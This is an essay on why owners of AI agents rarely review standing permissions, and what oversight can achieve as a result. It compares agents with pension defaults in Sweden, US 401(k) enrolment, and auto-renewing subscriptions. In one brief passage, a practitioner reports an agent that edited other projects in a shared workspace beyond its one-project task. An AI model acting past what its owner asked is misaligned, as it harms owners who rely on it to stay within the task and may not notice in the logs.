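# Oversight of AI agents by users who never revisit their settings

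## What an owner has to do to oversee an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and taking its own steps, using tools such as an email account or a web browser. A simple chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's process as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs something from the user.

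Suppose a person connects an agent to an email account, a calendar and a payment card so that it can take over some household administration. On the settings page, the person sets permissions for four kinds of action. The agent may read email, add and move calendar entries, and spend up to $50 on a purchase without asking, but it must ask before sending email. The setup takes five minutes, the agent works, and the person never opens the settings page again.

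Current products let users set limits on what an agent can do. Anthropic lets users choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action, and gives the example of a user who lets Claude read a calendar but wants to approve invitations. According to American Banker's *How agentic commerce redefines AI's role in payments*, Visa lets customers set spending limits and conditions on where, when and how an agent can spend.

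The person in the example is the agent's owner, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. Economists call this party the principal and have long studied what goes wrong when a principal hands work to someone who knows more about how the work is going. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies that analysis to AI. An agent that has read every message in an inbox knows things its owner doesn't. The usual remedy is monitoring, but this may fail when the agent works at great speed and scale or does things nobody would have predicted.

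### Standing permissions and two kinds of review

An owner gives a standing permission once, and it covers later actions until someone changes it or it ends. In the example, the agent has standing permission to read email, edit the calendar and spend under $50. Only outgoing email still needs the owner's approval each time.

Owners can also grant standing permissions without opening a settings page. Before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, it may show a card that describes the action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the card on some personal accounts includes an "Always allow" option, and one click on it during a task also approves supported future actions.

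If an owner doesn't choose a setting, the default applies, so defaults matter a great deal when owners are inattentive. They can help as well as hurt. The security researcher Cranor argues in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* that well-chosen defaults may give better security than most people would get by configuring the system themselves.

A standing permission can outlast the reason for it. The owner in the example may change jobs, and the inbox may fill with a client's contracts, but the agent can still read everything in it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that carry memory, permissions and other records from one session to the next. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning whatever entitles a stored record to influence an action. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but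 almost none for withdrawing them as circumstances change or letting them expire over time.

An owner can catch such a problem through unprompted review, which means going back on their own initiative to check the agent's settings, permissions or record of actions. In prompted review, the owner decides on a request, alert or reminder from the system. OpenAI leaves much of the unprompted review to its customers. Its *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users that they "can return later to review connected accounts", and its *ChatGPT agent* lists "Regularly review and manage app permissions in your settings" as a best practice but doesn't specify how often. ChatGPT agent can also repeat a finished task every day, week or month, and the owner can pause or delete these schedules on a separate page.

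Each "always allow" removes the prompts that would have brought the owner back. The owner in the example will see a request for every outgoing email but none for a $45 purchase, so they will discover a bad purchase only if they go looking or happen to notice it elsewhere.

### The four links

For a review of either kind to stop a harm, the owner has to look, read what is there, recognise the problem, and act before the damage happens. The chance of all four is a product of conditional probabilities:

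P(stop) = P(look) × P(read | look) × P(recognise | look, read) × P(act in time | look, read, recognise)

Each factor after P(look) is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. For illustration, if every factor were 50%, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%. The owner would then miss fifteen out of sixteen harms.

In this product, the review rate (the share of owners who carry out a review in a given period) measures whether owners look. The catch rate (the share of harmful actions or settings that a review stops) measures the other three links together. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If one owner in fifty looks, reviews will stop only 2% of harms even if those owners read and judge perfectly and can switch the agent off instantly, so a better activity log would not raise that figure.

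An owner has several chances to catch a harm that continues for months, such as a subscription nobody uses. If the chance of catching it were 6.25% each month and the months were independent, the chance of catching it within a year would be about 54%. The real figure would be lower because the months are not independent, and an owner who did not look in January probably will not look in February. The owner may have only one chance to catch a transfer to a fraudster, or none if the permission lets the payment through without a prompt.

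The chain simplifies Cranor's framework, in which a person has to notice a communication, keep attention on it long enough to process it, understand it and know what to do in response. Cranor cautions that people may skip or repeat steps. For example, an owner might see a strange charge on a card statement and cancel the card without opening the agent's settings.

Drawing on philosophy, psychology and law, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* for a related list of conditions. An effective overseer, in their view, needs the power to affect the system or its results, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. The chain of four steps assumes the owner already has such intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on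 the same conditions and suggests that designers could make good intentions more likely by making oversight more satisfying, though a household settings page seems unlikely to achieve this.

Reading an agent's output fails as a form of oversight partly because there is so much of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent produces plans, reasoning and records of tool use faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 42% of those who answered the question said they sometimes stop reading the agent's reasoning early, or skip it, because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

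Overreach is also hard to recognize because an agent can do more than the owner's task called for while staying within its permissions. One of the practitioners gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. Every action in the log would have been permitted, so the owner has to compare the log with what they wanted, which they may no longer remember exactly.

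An owner can act in time only if the agent's controls allow it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. Of the 21 research designs they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. OpenAI warns that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app or revoke access the user has already granted at the outside provider, so an owner who wants to end that access has to take further steps. Ways to undo harm are rarer still. Ding and colleagues found some mechanism for rolling back an agent's state in only 27 of their 435 works.

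### Why owners do not go back

Inertia means keeping an existing arrangement because changing it takes attention or effort, whether or not it still suits the person. An owner's silence is therefore poor evidence that they are content.

Some owners never revisit their settings simply because they forget. Cranor observes that non-experts generally take security actions in response to some communication, such as an alert or a tutorial, and that when they fail to act and there was no communication, its absence is probably part of the reason. An agent that works without notifying its owner gives them no prompt to check its settings.

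Checking an agent also takes effort. An owner who spends ten minutes on it today gets some chance of avoiding a loss months from now, and people put off that sort of chore even when they agree that it is worth doing. Deadlines make this worse. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything."

In the same survey, 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times. These are self-reports, but usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Some of that rise may come from people changing a cautious default to suit themselves. Experienced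 users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. That seems fair for a programmer sitting in front of the session, but it is less reassuring about the owner of a household agent, who has no session open to interrupt.

An owner can use an agent's clean record to judge how much to trust it, but after n tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred good purchases, for example, are consistent with a failure rate of 3%. This estimate assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones and that the owner would have noticed a failure, but an owner who has never opened the record of purchases does not know that all hundred were good.

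### When not looking is sensible

Sometimes an owner has correctly judged that checking is not worth the time. Let p be the chance that something has gone wrong, L the loss that the owner could still prevent, c the chance that a check would catch and stop it, and k the dollar value of the time a check takes. A check is worth making when p × c × L is greater than k. If there is a 1% chance of a $40 mistake and a 50% chance that a check would stop it, checking saves 20 cents on average, which does not justify ten minutes of the owner's time. If the possible loss is $5,000, the same check saves $25 on average.

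Not checking on an agent is justified neglect when its errors are so rare and minor that checking would take more effort than it saves, and harmful neglect when the expected loss from errors outweighs the effort of checking.

Most of what agents do now appears fairly safe to ignore. Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The estimate is limited because Claude classified the actions, the data come from one company, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Even at that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones.

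p and L can change while the owner's estimate of them stays the same. For example, the owner may raise the card's limit, the vendor may replace the underlying model, or confidential contracts may begin to arrive in the inbox. Neglect that was sensible can then become harmful without anything alerting the owner. The owner's estimate of L may also leave out effects on other people, such as the client whose contracts the agent can now read.

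### Habituation and the long watch

Prompts can remind an owner to check on an agent, but they become less effective through habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* attributes computer users' strong tendency to ignore security messages to overuse of those messages, and approval prompts in coding agents can have the same problem. If a prompt halts the agent until the owner answers, the owner will almost certainly see it, but can still click "allow" without reading it.

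A designer who cuts the number of prompts to avoid habituation may leave the owner with a long, quiet watch. People who watch for a rare event tend to get worse at spotting it as the watch goes on, which is called vigilance decline. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

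Mitchell and colleagues think the harm goes beyond lapses of attention. They draw on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system becomes able to do more, its operator loses more of the skill and situational awareness needed to step in. Their position paper's evidence on AI agents is early and includes users' own reports. The older research on automation is more extensive, but much of it concerns operators whose job was to watch the system, unlike the owner of a household agent.

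There is almost no long-run data on agent owners. Anthropic's usage figures cover a few months, and the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) covers a single simulated day. To see what people do with a standing arrangement over years, we have to look at older domains, and workplace pensions have some of the longest records.

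## Savers who stay in the pension fund they were assigned

The premium pension is a small, compulsory part of Sweden's public pension system. Of the total contribution rate of 18.5%, 2.5 percentage points go into an individual account, which the saver can invest in funds of their choice (Sundén, Palme and Soderlind, 2005, *Investment Choice in the Swedish Premium Pension Plan*). Swedes born after 1938 made their first choices in autumn 2000.

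Savers could choose up to five funds from a menu of 456. Anyone who chose none went into a default fund run by AP7, a state fund manager. At the time, that fund had low fees, was globally diversified, and mostly tracked the market instead of trying to beat it. The saver is in effect an owner who delegates to the fund manager, and the saver's choice, or lack of one, is a standing permission to invest the money.

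The economists Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu obtained every initial choice and every later trade by all 7,315,209 savers in the system from 2000 to 2016. In *When Nudges Are Forever* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), they concluded that the effects of the initial set-up seem to last nearly two decades, "if not forever". They had also considered that people might take the default out of laziness or procrastination and make a proper choice later, in which case the default would hardly matter after a few years.

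### Choosing once

The government wanted people to choose their own funds, and both it and the fund companies advertised heavily in 2000. About 67% of savers chose their own funds that year. The campaigns then shrank, and only 18% of the people who joined in 2001 did so, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*. By 2016 the figure was 0.9%, according to *The lasting impact of pension nudges* (2018), a trade-press account of the study. The drop in advertising probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because later entrants were mostly young people and immigrants, while the 2000 group included mid-career workers.

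The Decision Lab's *How default retirement funds enact long-lasting financial changes* reports that 27.4% of the study's savers who started in the default had moved to funds of their own choice by 2016, most of them within the first decade. Spread evenly over sixteen years, that is about 2% a year. Only 2.9% of those who had started with their own funds moved to the default, but until 2009 the rules barred savers from moving money from other funds into it. If all the moves came in the seven years after that, the rate was about 0.4% a year.

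Chicago Booth also reports a median of one trade a year for savers who had picked their own funds. This is hard to reconcile with so little movement between the two groups, or with more recent official counts. According to the Swedish Pensions Agency's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, 302,360 of 8,155,479 account holders switched funds in 2025. That is 3.7%, up from 2.9% in 2023. The agency attributes much of the recent growth in switches to its overhaul of the fund menu, for which it sent 607,000 letters, so some of these savers were responding to a prompt.

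However, the switching rate doesn't count savers who check their fund and decide to keep it. The agency also reports that 4.6 million people logged in to its website in 2025, about fifteen for every person who switched. Many of them will have come for something else, since the site also handles pension forecasts and housing supplements. Some savers will also have checked their funds without logging in, by reading the yearly mailed statement. The share who reviewed their funds that year could therefore be several times the 3.7% who switched, but nobody has measured it directly.

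### The default fund begins to borrow

In 2010 the government allowed the default fund to use up to 50% leverage, which means investing borrowed money on top of the savers' own. At that limit, the fund would hold $150 of shares for every $100 of savings, so a 20% fall in shares would lose the saver $30 instead of $20, before borrowing costs. The fund started using leverage in 2011, according to Gosling, who writes for a British pension provider. It did so through total return swaps, contracts that pay the return on an investment without the fund having to buy it. According to lecture slides by the Yale economist James Choi, the fund's exposure to shares is 125% of savings for people up to age 55 and declines after that.

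Millions of people thus had a riskier investment than the one they had been given. *The lasting impact of pension nudges* reports that only about 300 in every million left, or 0.03%, but doesn't say over what period. This can't be a yearly rate for all departures if 2% a year is roughly right for the whole period, so it probably covers a short window or one kind of move. Even so, there was no wave of departures, although Chicago Booth notes that savers could have switched to a fund almost identical to the original default.

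The first of the four links an owner needs for a successful review probably failed for most of these people. The new mandate did not change what they paid in, and most would not draw the money for decades, so nothing in an ordinary month would have prompted them to visit the fund's page.

### Allra

Allra's savers, by contrast, had plenty of reasons to check on their funds. Allra was a private company that offered four funds, and at the start of 2017 it managed about $2 billion for 123,217 premium pension savers. In January, journalists began to report self-serving deals by company officials. In the following week, 1.4% of Allra's savers, roughly 1,700 people, sold.

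The government then stopped new savers from joining Allra's funds, and on 16 March the company's auditor, Deloitte, reported it to the authorities and later resigned. A month after Deloitte's report, 32% of the savers who had been with Allra at the start of the year had left. *Financial fraud and individual investment behavior* (Hagen and Malisa, 2022) used individual records to study the same events and likewise found that two-thirds of the affected savers did not move their money. Those who stayed were on average younger and of lower socioeconomic status, and defaults had more influence on them. Most of those who left went to the state-run fund.

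Hagen and Malisa found that most of Allra's savers had come to its expensive, poorly performing funds through a financial adviser to whom they paid a subscription. These savers had left the default or never been in it, but that does not show they were attentive, since most had let an adviser choose who managed their money. Some of the 27.4% who left the default may also have relied on advisers, in which case even 2% a year overstates how many savers reviewed their own arrangements.

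An earlier review would not have helped much. The Allra court case concerned events in 2012, according to European Pensions' *Success for Swedish Pensions Agency as Allra loses appeal*. The press stories came about five years later. A saver who checked the fund's page in 2014 would have had to recognise a fraud that the authorities had not yet exposed. Amedeus Malisa's thesis, *Pensions, retirement behaviour and financial fraud victimisation*, studies six companies expelled from the system and finds that more intelligent savers were more likely than others to leave them after the fraud came out, but not before.

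Savers who did nothing still got some money back. An appeal court sentenced Allra representatives to prison and ordered them to pay about SEK 170 million in damages. According to European Pensions' *Swedish Pensions Authority reclaims further SEK 48m of Allra compensation for savers*, the pensions agency has been crediting compensation to savers' accounts automatically, in one round to more than 86,000 people. Most of those payments were between SEK 100 and SEK 1,000. Savers did not have to log in or file a claim, which suits a group in which two-thirds had not reacted to the fraud.

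### Whether staying was a mistake

Savers have mostly done well by staying in the default fund. Borrowing raised the fund's returns as well as its risk, and only 13% of people who chose their own funds have beaten the default over the long term, according to an agency study covered in European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden’s premium pension system outperform*. The study also found that people who switched more often had lower average returns. According to Choi's slides, the premium pension is small compared with a household's other pensions, so even an aggressive fund leaves the household's overall risk fairly low.

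Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu are less comfortable with the borrowing. They doubt that informed citizens would choose a fund with 50% leverage, and think anyone who wants one should have to ask for it. Good returns don't settle this disagreement. Savers who never learned of the new mandate did well because markets rose and AP7 managed the money competently, but the same inattention left other savers with Allra. The Swedish figures are therefore good evidence that people fail to react when a delegate changes, but much weaker evidence that this leaves them worse off.

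Letters from the agency help somewhat. Malisa's thesis uses the fact that they reached different parts of the country at different times, and finds that they measurably increased trading. The effect was small because few savers engaged with the letters, but those who did rearrange their funds had better performance and lower fees in the following years. This seems at odds with the finding that frequent switchers do worse, but changing funds once after reading about one's fees may differ from repeatedly chasing returns.

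The agency has also looked into an optional yearly reminder for savers who have left the default to check that their funds still suit them, and it was ready to start development in 2026. But after surveying pensioners and finding little interest in or knowledge of fund saving and risk, Pensionsmyndigheten concluded that savers need to rely more on experts and the design of the system to make decisions. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu would go further and hold a "restart", since many participants, perhaps most, had paid no attention to their holdings for nearly twenty years.

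### Automatic enrolment in the United States

American evidence on defaults comes mainly from the 401(k), a retirement account that employers offer and often add matching contributions to. In older plans, new employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up and they can opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea made the effect of this change famous with a 2001 study of one company that switched. They found that participation rose greatly, but some employees stayed at the low default contribution and saved less than they would have chosen on their own.

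In later work, the gap between the two systems was largest early on, because many of the people who had to sign up for themselves eventually did. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces a graph from a 2007 paper by John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Madrian. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment, participation was about 25% after one month, 55% after two and 80% by the twentieth. Participation was clearly higher under automatic enrolment, and nearly universal by about month 34.

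In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how this catching up affected savings. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same balance by the time the person left. They assumed a 5% return, and subtracted withdrawals and any employer money the person had not stayed long enough to keep.

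Extrapolating from employees' first year on the job, as early studies had encouraged, automatic savings policies appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income across the nine firms. The full calculation put the increase at 0.6% of income, which is 77% less. Part of the reason is that employees who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions later. Others left before they were entitled to the full employer match, or cashed out their savings when they left.

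Many savers also refused automatic increases in their contributions. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly by counting who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could observe what employees did when the increase came due, only 43% accepted the first one, and acceptance had fallen to 29% by the third increase date. Vanguard, a large plan administrator, has found higher acceptance, at around 60%. Choi and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because the increase date was more noticeable to employees in their sample.

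Savers in Sweden, by contrast, barely responded to a large change in risk. An automatic increase reduces the next paycheck, and the employee may know the date in advance, whereas leverage inside a fund doesn't change the money a saver handles each month. People seem far more likely to respond to a change they can feel, though they don't always. In the United Kingdom, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum pension contribution went from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income, perhaps because leaving also meant giving up a growing employer contribution.

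### Changing jobs as a moment of review

Leaving a job interrupts an American saver's inertia. Contributions to the old plan stop, the saver can leave the balance there or move it, and a new employer's plan has its own default. In Vanguard plans with automatic features, 29% of new employees had left within one year and 52% within three. A review tied to leaving would therefore reach about half of new employees within three years, far more than the roughly 2% of Swedish default savers who moved each year.

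But the decisions people make at that point are often bad for their retirement. In the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, 42% of balances were cashed out when employees left. They call the job change "a key weakness" in the American system. One explanation they cite is present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. A person with this bias keeps saving because opting out takes effort today, then spends the savings when leaving the job makes the cash easy to reach.

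Some of the withdrawals happen without a decision by the saver. The law allows employers to cash out a balance under $1,000 unless the departing employee asks them to move it to a retirement account. For these savers, cashing out is the new default, and it is worse than the previous one. Savers who join another firm with automatic increases may also start again at the lowest contribution rate, however high their rate had risen at the last firm.

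A life event can be a good occasion for a review if someone asks the person to make a decision then, and if the result of doing nothing is acceptable. A Swedish saver who changes jobs keeps the same premium pension account, because it belongs to the public system. This protects the savings from being cashed out, but it also gives the saver no reason to look at the fund when changing jobs. An expiring payment card can prompt people to review their subscriptions. Someone who changes jobs may get no similar prompt to review the settings of their household agent.

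### From fund managers to agents

When a vendor replaces an agent's model or the mode it starts in, the agent changes much as the Swedish default fund did, while every permission on the settings page stays the same. Since so few Swedish savers left after the fund began borrowing, a vendor shouldn't treat continued use after such a change as approval. The Allra case suggests that most owners could still be with a delegate three months after public reports of its wrongdoing, at least if moving is up to them.

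The comparison with pension savers is weaker when an agent's owner sees what it produces. A pension fund has no daily output, and a saver can go thirty years without needing anything from it. An agent that books the wrong train or sends a rude reply will usually draw a complaint, and its owner may then check the settings even without planning a review. Things an agent does silently, such as reading every message in an inbox, are much less likely to prompt a check, so the pension figures are probably a better guide for those permissions.

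Pension savers also have more time and more protection than the owners of AI agents. Allra's savers could still move what remained of their money months after the first reports, and they had an auditor, a public agency and the courts working on their behalf whether or not they paid attention. An agent may complete a mistaken payment in seconds, and often only the owner is in a position to notice it. Subscriptions are a closer comparison, because each one puts a regular charge on a statement that the owner could read.

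## Subscriptions that renew without a decision

A customer who signs up for an automatically renewing subscription in effect gives the company standing permission to charge their card every month until they cancel. Many subscribers don't keep track of these charges, even though they appear on every statement. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The average respondent spent more than three times their first estimate.

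Someone who has paid for a streaming service for two years may use it every evening or may have forgotten about it, and the payment records look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, Einav and colleagues looked at what happens when a bank replaces the subscriber's card.

### When the card changes

When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the old details stop working, so the subscriber usually has to give the seller new ones. A subscriber who does nothing then loses the subscription, whereas before the replacement it would have renewed. If people had been reviewing their subscriptions all along, a new card would make little difference to how many leave, because those who no longer wanted the service would already have cancelled.

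Einav and colleagues used transactions from a large American payment card network between August 2017 and December 2021. They chose ten large services, which they could not name, in areas such as entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. They selected accounts whose card changed exactly 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up, and followed the resulting 635,021 account-service pairs for two years.

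In an ordinary month, about 2% of the original subscribers left. Around a card replacement, about 8% left per month. That figure is an average over two months, because the data don't show exactly when the new card took over. If one of those months was ordinary, about 14% left in the other, seven times the usual number.

An example shows why the jump is informative. Suppose a service keeps 100 subscribers, and each month two of them stop wanting it. If everyone paid attention, two people would cancel each month. If each unwilling subscriber has only an 18% chance of paying attention in any month, unwilling subscribers build up to about 11, and from then on two also cancel each month. But if all the cards change at once, 11 people leave, compared with only two if everyone had been paying attention.

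The full model lets each person's interest in the service drift over time. A subscriber's net value v is what the service is worth to them in a month, minus its price, and it follows

v(t) = ρ × v(t−1) + ε(t)

where ρ sets how long an interest lasts and ε is a random shock. With probability λ, the subscriber pays attention that month and cancels if v is below zero. Otherwise the subscription renews, whatever v is. In the month after a card replacement, the model assumes that everyone pays attention.

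Across the ten services, the average estimate of λ, the chance that a subscriber makes a real decision in a given month, was 0.18, or about one decision every five or six months. The estimates ranged from 0.045 to 0.50, and half of the services had a λ of 0.11 or lower. If months are independent, 9% of subscribers would go a year without a decision at a λ of 0.18, and 58% would at 0.045.

The jump has other possible explanations. Some people may have moved the subscription to a different card, which would look like a cancellation. Einav and colleagues checked grocery and gas spending on the account and found that it returned almost exactly to its old level, so people had not generally abandoned the new card. Others may have wanted the service but never got round to entering the new details. About 20% of accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within the two years, although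 that figure covers all stoppages, not only those around a card change.

The same pattern also fits a model in which subscribers are fully attentive every month but find cancelling a hassle, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, partly because studies that compare the two directly support that view. The hassle model also produces some implausibly large cancellation costs.

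Even with these doubts, 18% a month is far above the roughly 2% of Swedish default savers who moved each year. Some of the difference arises because the 18% includes people who think about a subscription and decide to keep it.

In the model's estimate, sellers' revenue was 87% higher on average than if the same subscribers had always paid attention, with increases ranging from 14% to 230% depending on the service. At the service with the largest effect, subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 if they had always paid attention. Customers who had taken cash advances on their cards, which economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication, were less attentive than others.

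### Paying for a gym after the last visit

Gyms log visits, so researchers can see when a member stopped going but kept paying. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who cancelled did so an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit. At the two more expensive clubs, where unsubsidized membership was $70 to $85 a month, that delay would cost about $160 to $200.

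This average includes only members who cancelled, so it leaves out anyone still paying when the study ended. But some of the delay probably comes from hope rather than forgetfulness, since a member who has stopped going may intend to start again. Members predicted they would go 9.5 times a month but went about four times.

The clubs also offered two contracts with opposite defaults. The monthly contract renewed until the member cancelled, while the annual one ended after twelve months unless the member signed up again. Monthly members paid more per month for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people are overconfident about how much they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they don't.

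### Readers who expected to forget

If overconfidence were the only cause, people would accept automatic renewal without hesitation, because they would expect to cancel in time. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested this in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* with about 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, readers who reached the paywall saw one of eight trial offers at random. The trial lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. Half of the offers renewed automatically into a paid subscription, and the other half ended unless the reader renewed. The full price was €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that.

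During the trial period, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription when their offer renewed automatically. Miller and colleagues calculate that automatic renewal put readers off about as much as adding €4 to the price of the trial. Many readers evidently suspected they would fail to cancel.

Those who did accept were often right to worry. In the months after the trial, readers in the automatic-renewal groups spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed, even though fewer of them had accepted the offer. Among people who took the two-week €0.99 trial with automatic renewal and were still subscribed afterwards, only 49% visited the site in the next two weeks, compared with 91% of those who had actively renewed. These groups are small, at 85 and 75 people, but the gap is large.

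The researchers modeled readers' choices over 21 months and estimate that 46% of readers were inert. An inert reader who wanted to cancel had an 85% chance of not doing so in any given month. The remaining 15% chance of acting is close to the 18% from the American card data, though the two studies used different methods in different countries. At 15% a month, about one in seven inert readers who wanted to cancel would still be paying a year later.

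The model also estimated that 92% of inert readers knew this about themselves, though other versions gave figures as low as 83%. These percentages depend on assumptions, such as that people foresee their inertia either exactly or not at all. The drop in take-up, by contrast, was measured directly by comparing randomly assigned groups, and it is hard to explain unless many readers thought ahead.

This changes how to read the gym results and the card data, which cover only people who had already signed up. Readers who foresaw the problem often stayed away, which left a larger share of customers who had not foreseen it. In the newspaper model, naive readers could be up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. Owners who click "always allow" for an AI agent may be a similarly skewed group, since cautious owners may refuse and never appear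 in data about forgotten permissions.

Foresight probably helps less with agents, though. A newspaper reader can weigh a free trial against the risk of paying €34.99 a month, but an owner who lets an agent read an inbox sees no price and may not think about the harm a forgotten permission could cause.

### Reminders and easier exits

From January 2027, the UK will require sellers to remind customers about their subscriptions, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The government brought the start date forward in August 2026. According to the UK government's *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living*, the country has about 155 million active subscriptions, and consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on ones they don't want. RPC's *UK Government responds to consultation on new subscription contracts regime* (2026) gives an estimate of roughly 10 million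 unwanted subscriptions, or about one in fifteen. Citizens Advice, a charity, found that 26% of UK adults had taken out a subscription by accident within a year.

The law firm TLT's guide, *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*, sets out the main duties. A seller must send a reminder before a renewal payment at least once every six months, or before each payment if payments are less frequent. The reminder must be something the customer can keep, such as a letter, email or text message, so an in-app notification that disappears doesn't count. Customers get 14 days to cancel after a free or discounted trial becomes a paid contract, and again whenever a contract renews for a year or more. Sellers must also let customers who signed up online cancel online.

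A reminder prompts customers to review a subscription, but it still renews if they do nothing. Einav and colleagues simulated a stricter rule, under which a subscription ends unless the customer actively renews it every six months. In the simulation, this rule removed 45% of the extra revenue that sellers earned from inattention. Reminders should remove less, because customers who ignore them keep paying. Regulators have gone further than reminders for apps that read bank accounts, where consent can lapse unless the customer renews it.

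Nobody can yet measure the effect of the British reminders because the rules aren't in force. The UK government's *Consumers to save around £400 million every year from government crackdown* forecasts savings of a quarter of the £1.6 billion. That would make the whole package more than half as effective as the simulated six-month rule. This seems optimistic if the reminders work no better than the Swedish pension letters, which few savers engaged with, though easier exits and the new cancellation periods could make up some of the shortfall.

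New UK subscription rules may not help the people who have forgotten their subscriptions for longest. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* quotes draft guidance that limits the rules to contracts made on or after 1 January 2027, so an unwanted subscription from 2023 would continue without the new reminders. The regulations still needed Parliament's approval in early December 2026.

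If a seller fails to send a reminder, the customer will normally be able to reclaim payments made from the time of the breach until cancellation, without having to prove a loss. But the customer still has to notice and cancel, and TLT explains that a seller can contest the refund by showing that the customer took unreasonably long. Slow customers lose the most to inertia, so this exception could weaken the remedy for the customers who need it most.

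The United States concentrated on making subscriptions easier to cancel. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule that required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. An appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025 because the agency had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*. The ruling restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs, where the seller announces each item and charges customers who don't decline it.

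The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 with a request for public comments, due by 13 April. The agency could then propose a new rule or take no further action (Covington, *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026). New York City adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July without waiting for the FTC (Bode, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*, 2026).

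The FTC can also bring cases without the new rule. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement included $1.5 billion for refunds, and some customers who had rarely used Prime received theirs without filing a claim. Like the compensation for Allra's savers, the refunds helped people who had never checked what they were signed up for, but only after years of payments and a federal lawsuit.

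How much easy cancellation would help depends on why people stay. It helps someone who has decided to leave and is stuck in a phone queue. But if Einav and colleagues are right that inattention matters more, most unwilling subscribers never look for the cancel button.

### What the seller gains

Sellers in the card data gain a lot from inattention, but the 87% figure holds the initial group of subscribers fixed. The newspaper experiment also counts the people whom automatic renewal drives away. Over the whole period, 23% fewer readers subscribed if their first offer renewed automatically. The newspaper still earned about 2.5 cents more per reader shown an automatically renewing offer, but the difference was no longer statistically significant from month 16. A firm that judges its offers by the first few months of revenue would choose automatic renewal and might never find out how many customers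 it had lost.

Sellers can also influence how attentive customers are. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) develops a theory in which a trial's length mainly serves to manage the customer's attention. On this account, a seller may choose a trial length so that customers lose track of the end date, even if they don't need that long to judge the product.

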